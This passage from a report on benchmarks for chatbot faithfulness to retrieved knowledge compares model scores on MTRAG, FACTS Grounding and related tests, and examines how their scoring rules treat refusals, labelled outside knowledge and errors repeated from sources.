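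Researchers could test how models handle a conflict between the passage and their memory by changing one fact in the passage, keeping the conversation fixed, and seeing whether the reply changes accordingly. They would need to check beforehand that the model can produce the old fact from memory, and to run the test both with and without an earlier message that states the old fact.

### How recent models score

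Bondarenko and colleagues tested their component models separately on the shared task's 507 items. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Faithfulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.84 | 0.71 |

These scores come from a competing team's own runs, and only Claude's prompt included worked examples. The organisers' judges gave the team's full system 0.783, while the team's own judge gave it 0.819, so the single models' scores may also be slightly too high. The scores also include the easy unanswerable questions.

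IBM's own results on MTRAG-UN, from February 2026, are much lower. Of 13 open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b had the highest faithfulness score with the right passages, at 0.65. With search results, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 30B tied for the highest score, at 0.60. The annotators' answers scored 0.85 with the right passages and 0.69 with search results. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored only 0.47 and 0.46, respectively. The questions, prompts and judges all differ from the shared task's, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.65 doesn't establish a gap between commercial and open models.

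Systems that also have to search for the knowledge themselves have a harder job. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Elchafei, Emam and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.65 from the judge that compares replies with the reference answer, but only 0.27 for faithfulness and 0.32 overall. A reply can evidently resemble the right answer even when the retrieved passages don't support it.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding is better known, but it tests single requests rather than conversations, so it is useful here only as evidence about long documents. Each prompt contains one request, one document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. In Kaggle's December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported in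 March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%.

Those percentages should be read with caution because two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every reply. Cheng and colleagues compared the models' judgments with people's on 320 replies, about 79% of which people found grounded. The published figures imply that GPT-5 flagged 115 replies as ungrounded and that people agreed on only 46. It also missed 22 that people had marked as ungrounded. Overall, these errors will tend to make models look worse than they are. The top score on the first version's leaderboard was 83.6% (Google DeepMind, 2024), but different models judged those replies, so the lower scores since then aren't a sign of decline.

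None of these scores comes from BEGIN or FaithDial. Researchers have run newer models on FaithDial, including Qwen2.5 14B and Dream 7B, but these two are too small to represent the leading commercial systems.

### Repeat, decline or add?

If the passages don't contain the answer, a chatbot can say so or answer from memory and label the answer as its own. If the passages are wrong, it can repeat the error or point out that they disagree with what it remembers. The benchmarks' scoring rules have mostly determined which of these responses count as correct.

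| Benchmark | Declines when the knowledge is silent | Adds labelled outside knowledge | Repeats an error in the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | Correct, ideally with something useful from the knowledge | Hallucination | Faithful |
| MTRAG | Full marks | Zero if no answer exists, unless the judge reads the reply as a refusal | Supported |
| K-FinHallu | Correct | Hallucination | Faithful |
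| FACTS Grounding | Grounded, but fails if it doesn't address the request | Inaccurate | Accurate |

The rules all treat outside knowledge the same way, whether or not the reply labels it. "The documents don't say, but I believe it was 1958" is rated no better than the bare claim that it was 1958, although the label shows the reader which part to check. This is defensible where an operator wants replies only from its own documents. Cho and colleagues make this case for finance, where financial rules change and a model's memory goes out of date. Ignoring the label is harder to defend for a general assistant, whose users would often rather have a labelled guess than no answer.

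FACTS Grounding's judges disqualify replies that are too vague to meet the request, which helps keep models from scoring well with grounded but unhelpful replies. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" may be fully grounded, but it doesn't tell the user why revenue fell. MTRAG-UN has a separate, stricter check for replies to vague questions. It gives no credit for "I can't answer because I don't have your location", because the reply doesn't ask for the location.

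When the knowledge contains errors, the chatbot's best option under the present rules is to attribute claims to their source. "The bank's page gives the fee as $20" stays true even if the page is out of date, and any of these judges should accept it because it closely follows the page. It also tells the user where to check the fee. Adding that the figure seems old would be more helpful, but a strict judge would mark that remark as unsupported.

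In practice, users hold the chatbot responsible for its sources. The assessors of the Korean financial service counted answers based on outdated documents as one category of faulty reply. Under the FaithDial paper's definition, a reply that accurately repeats such a document is still faithful.
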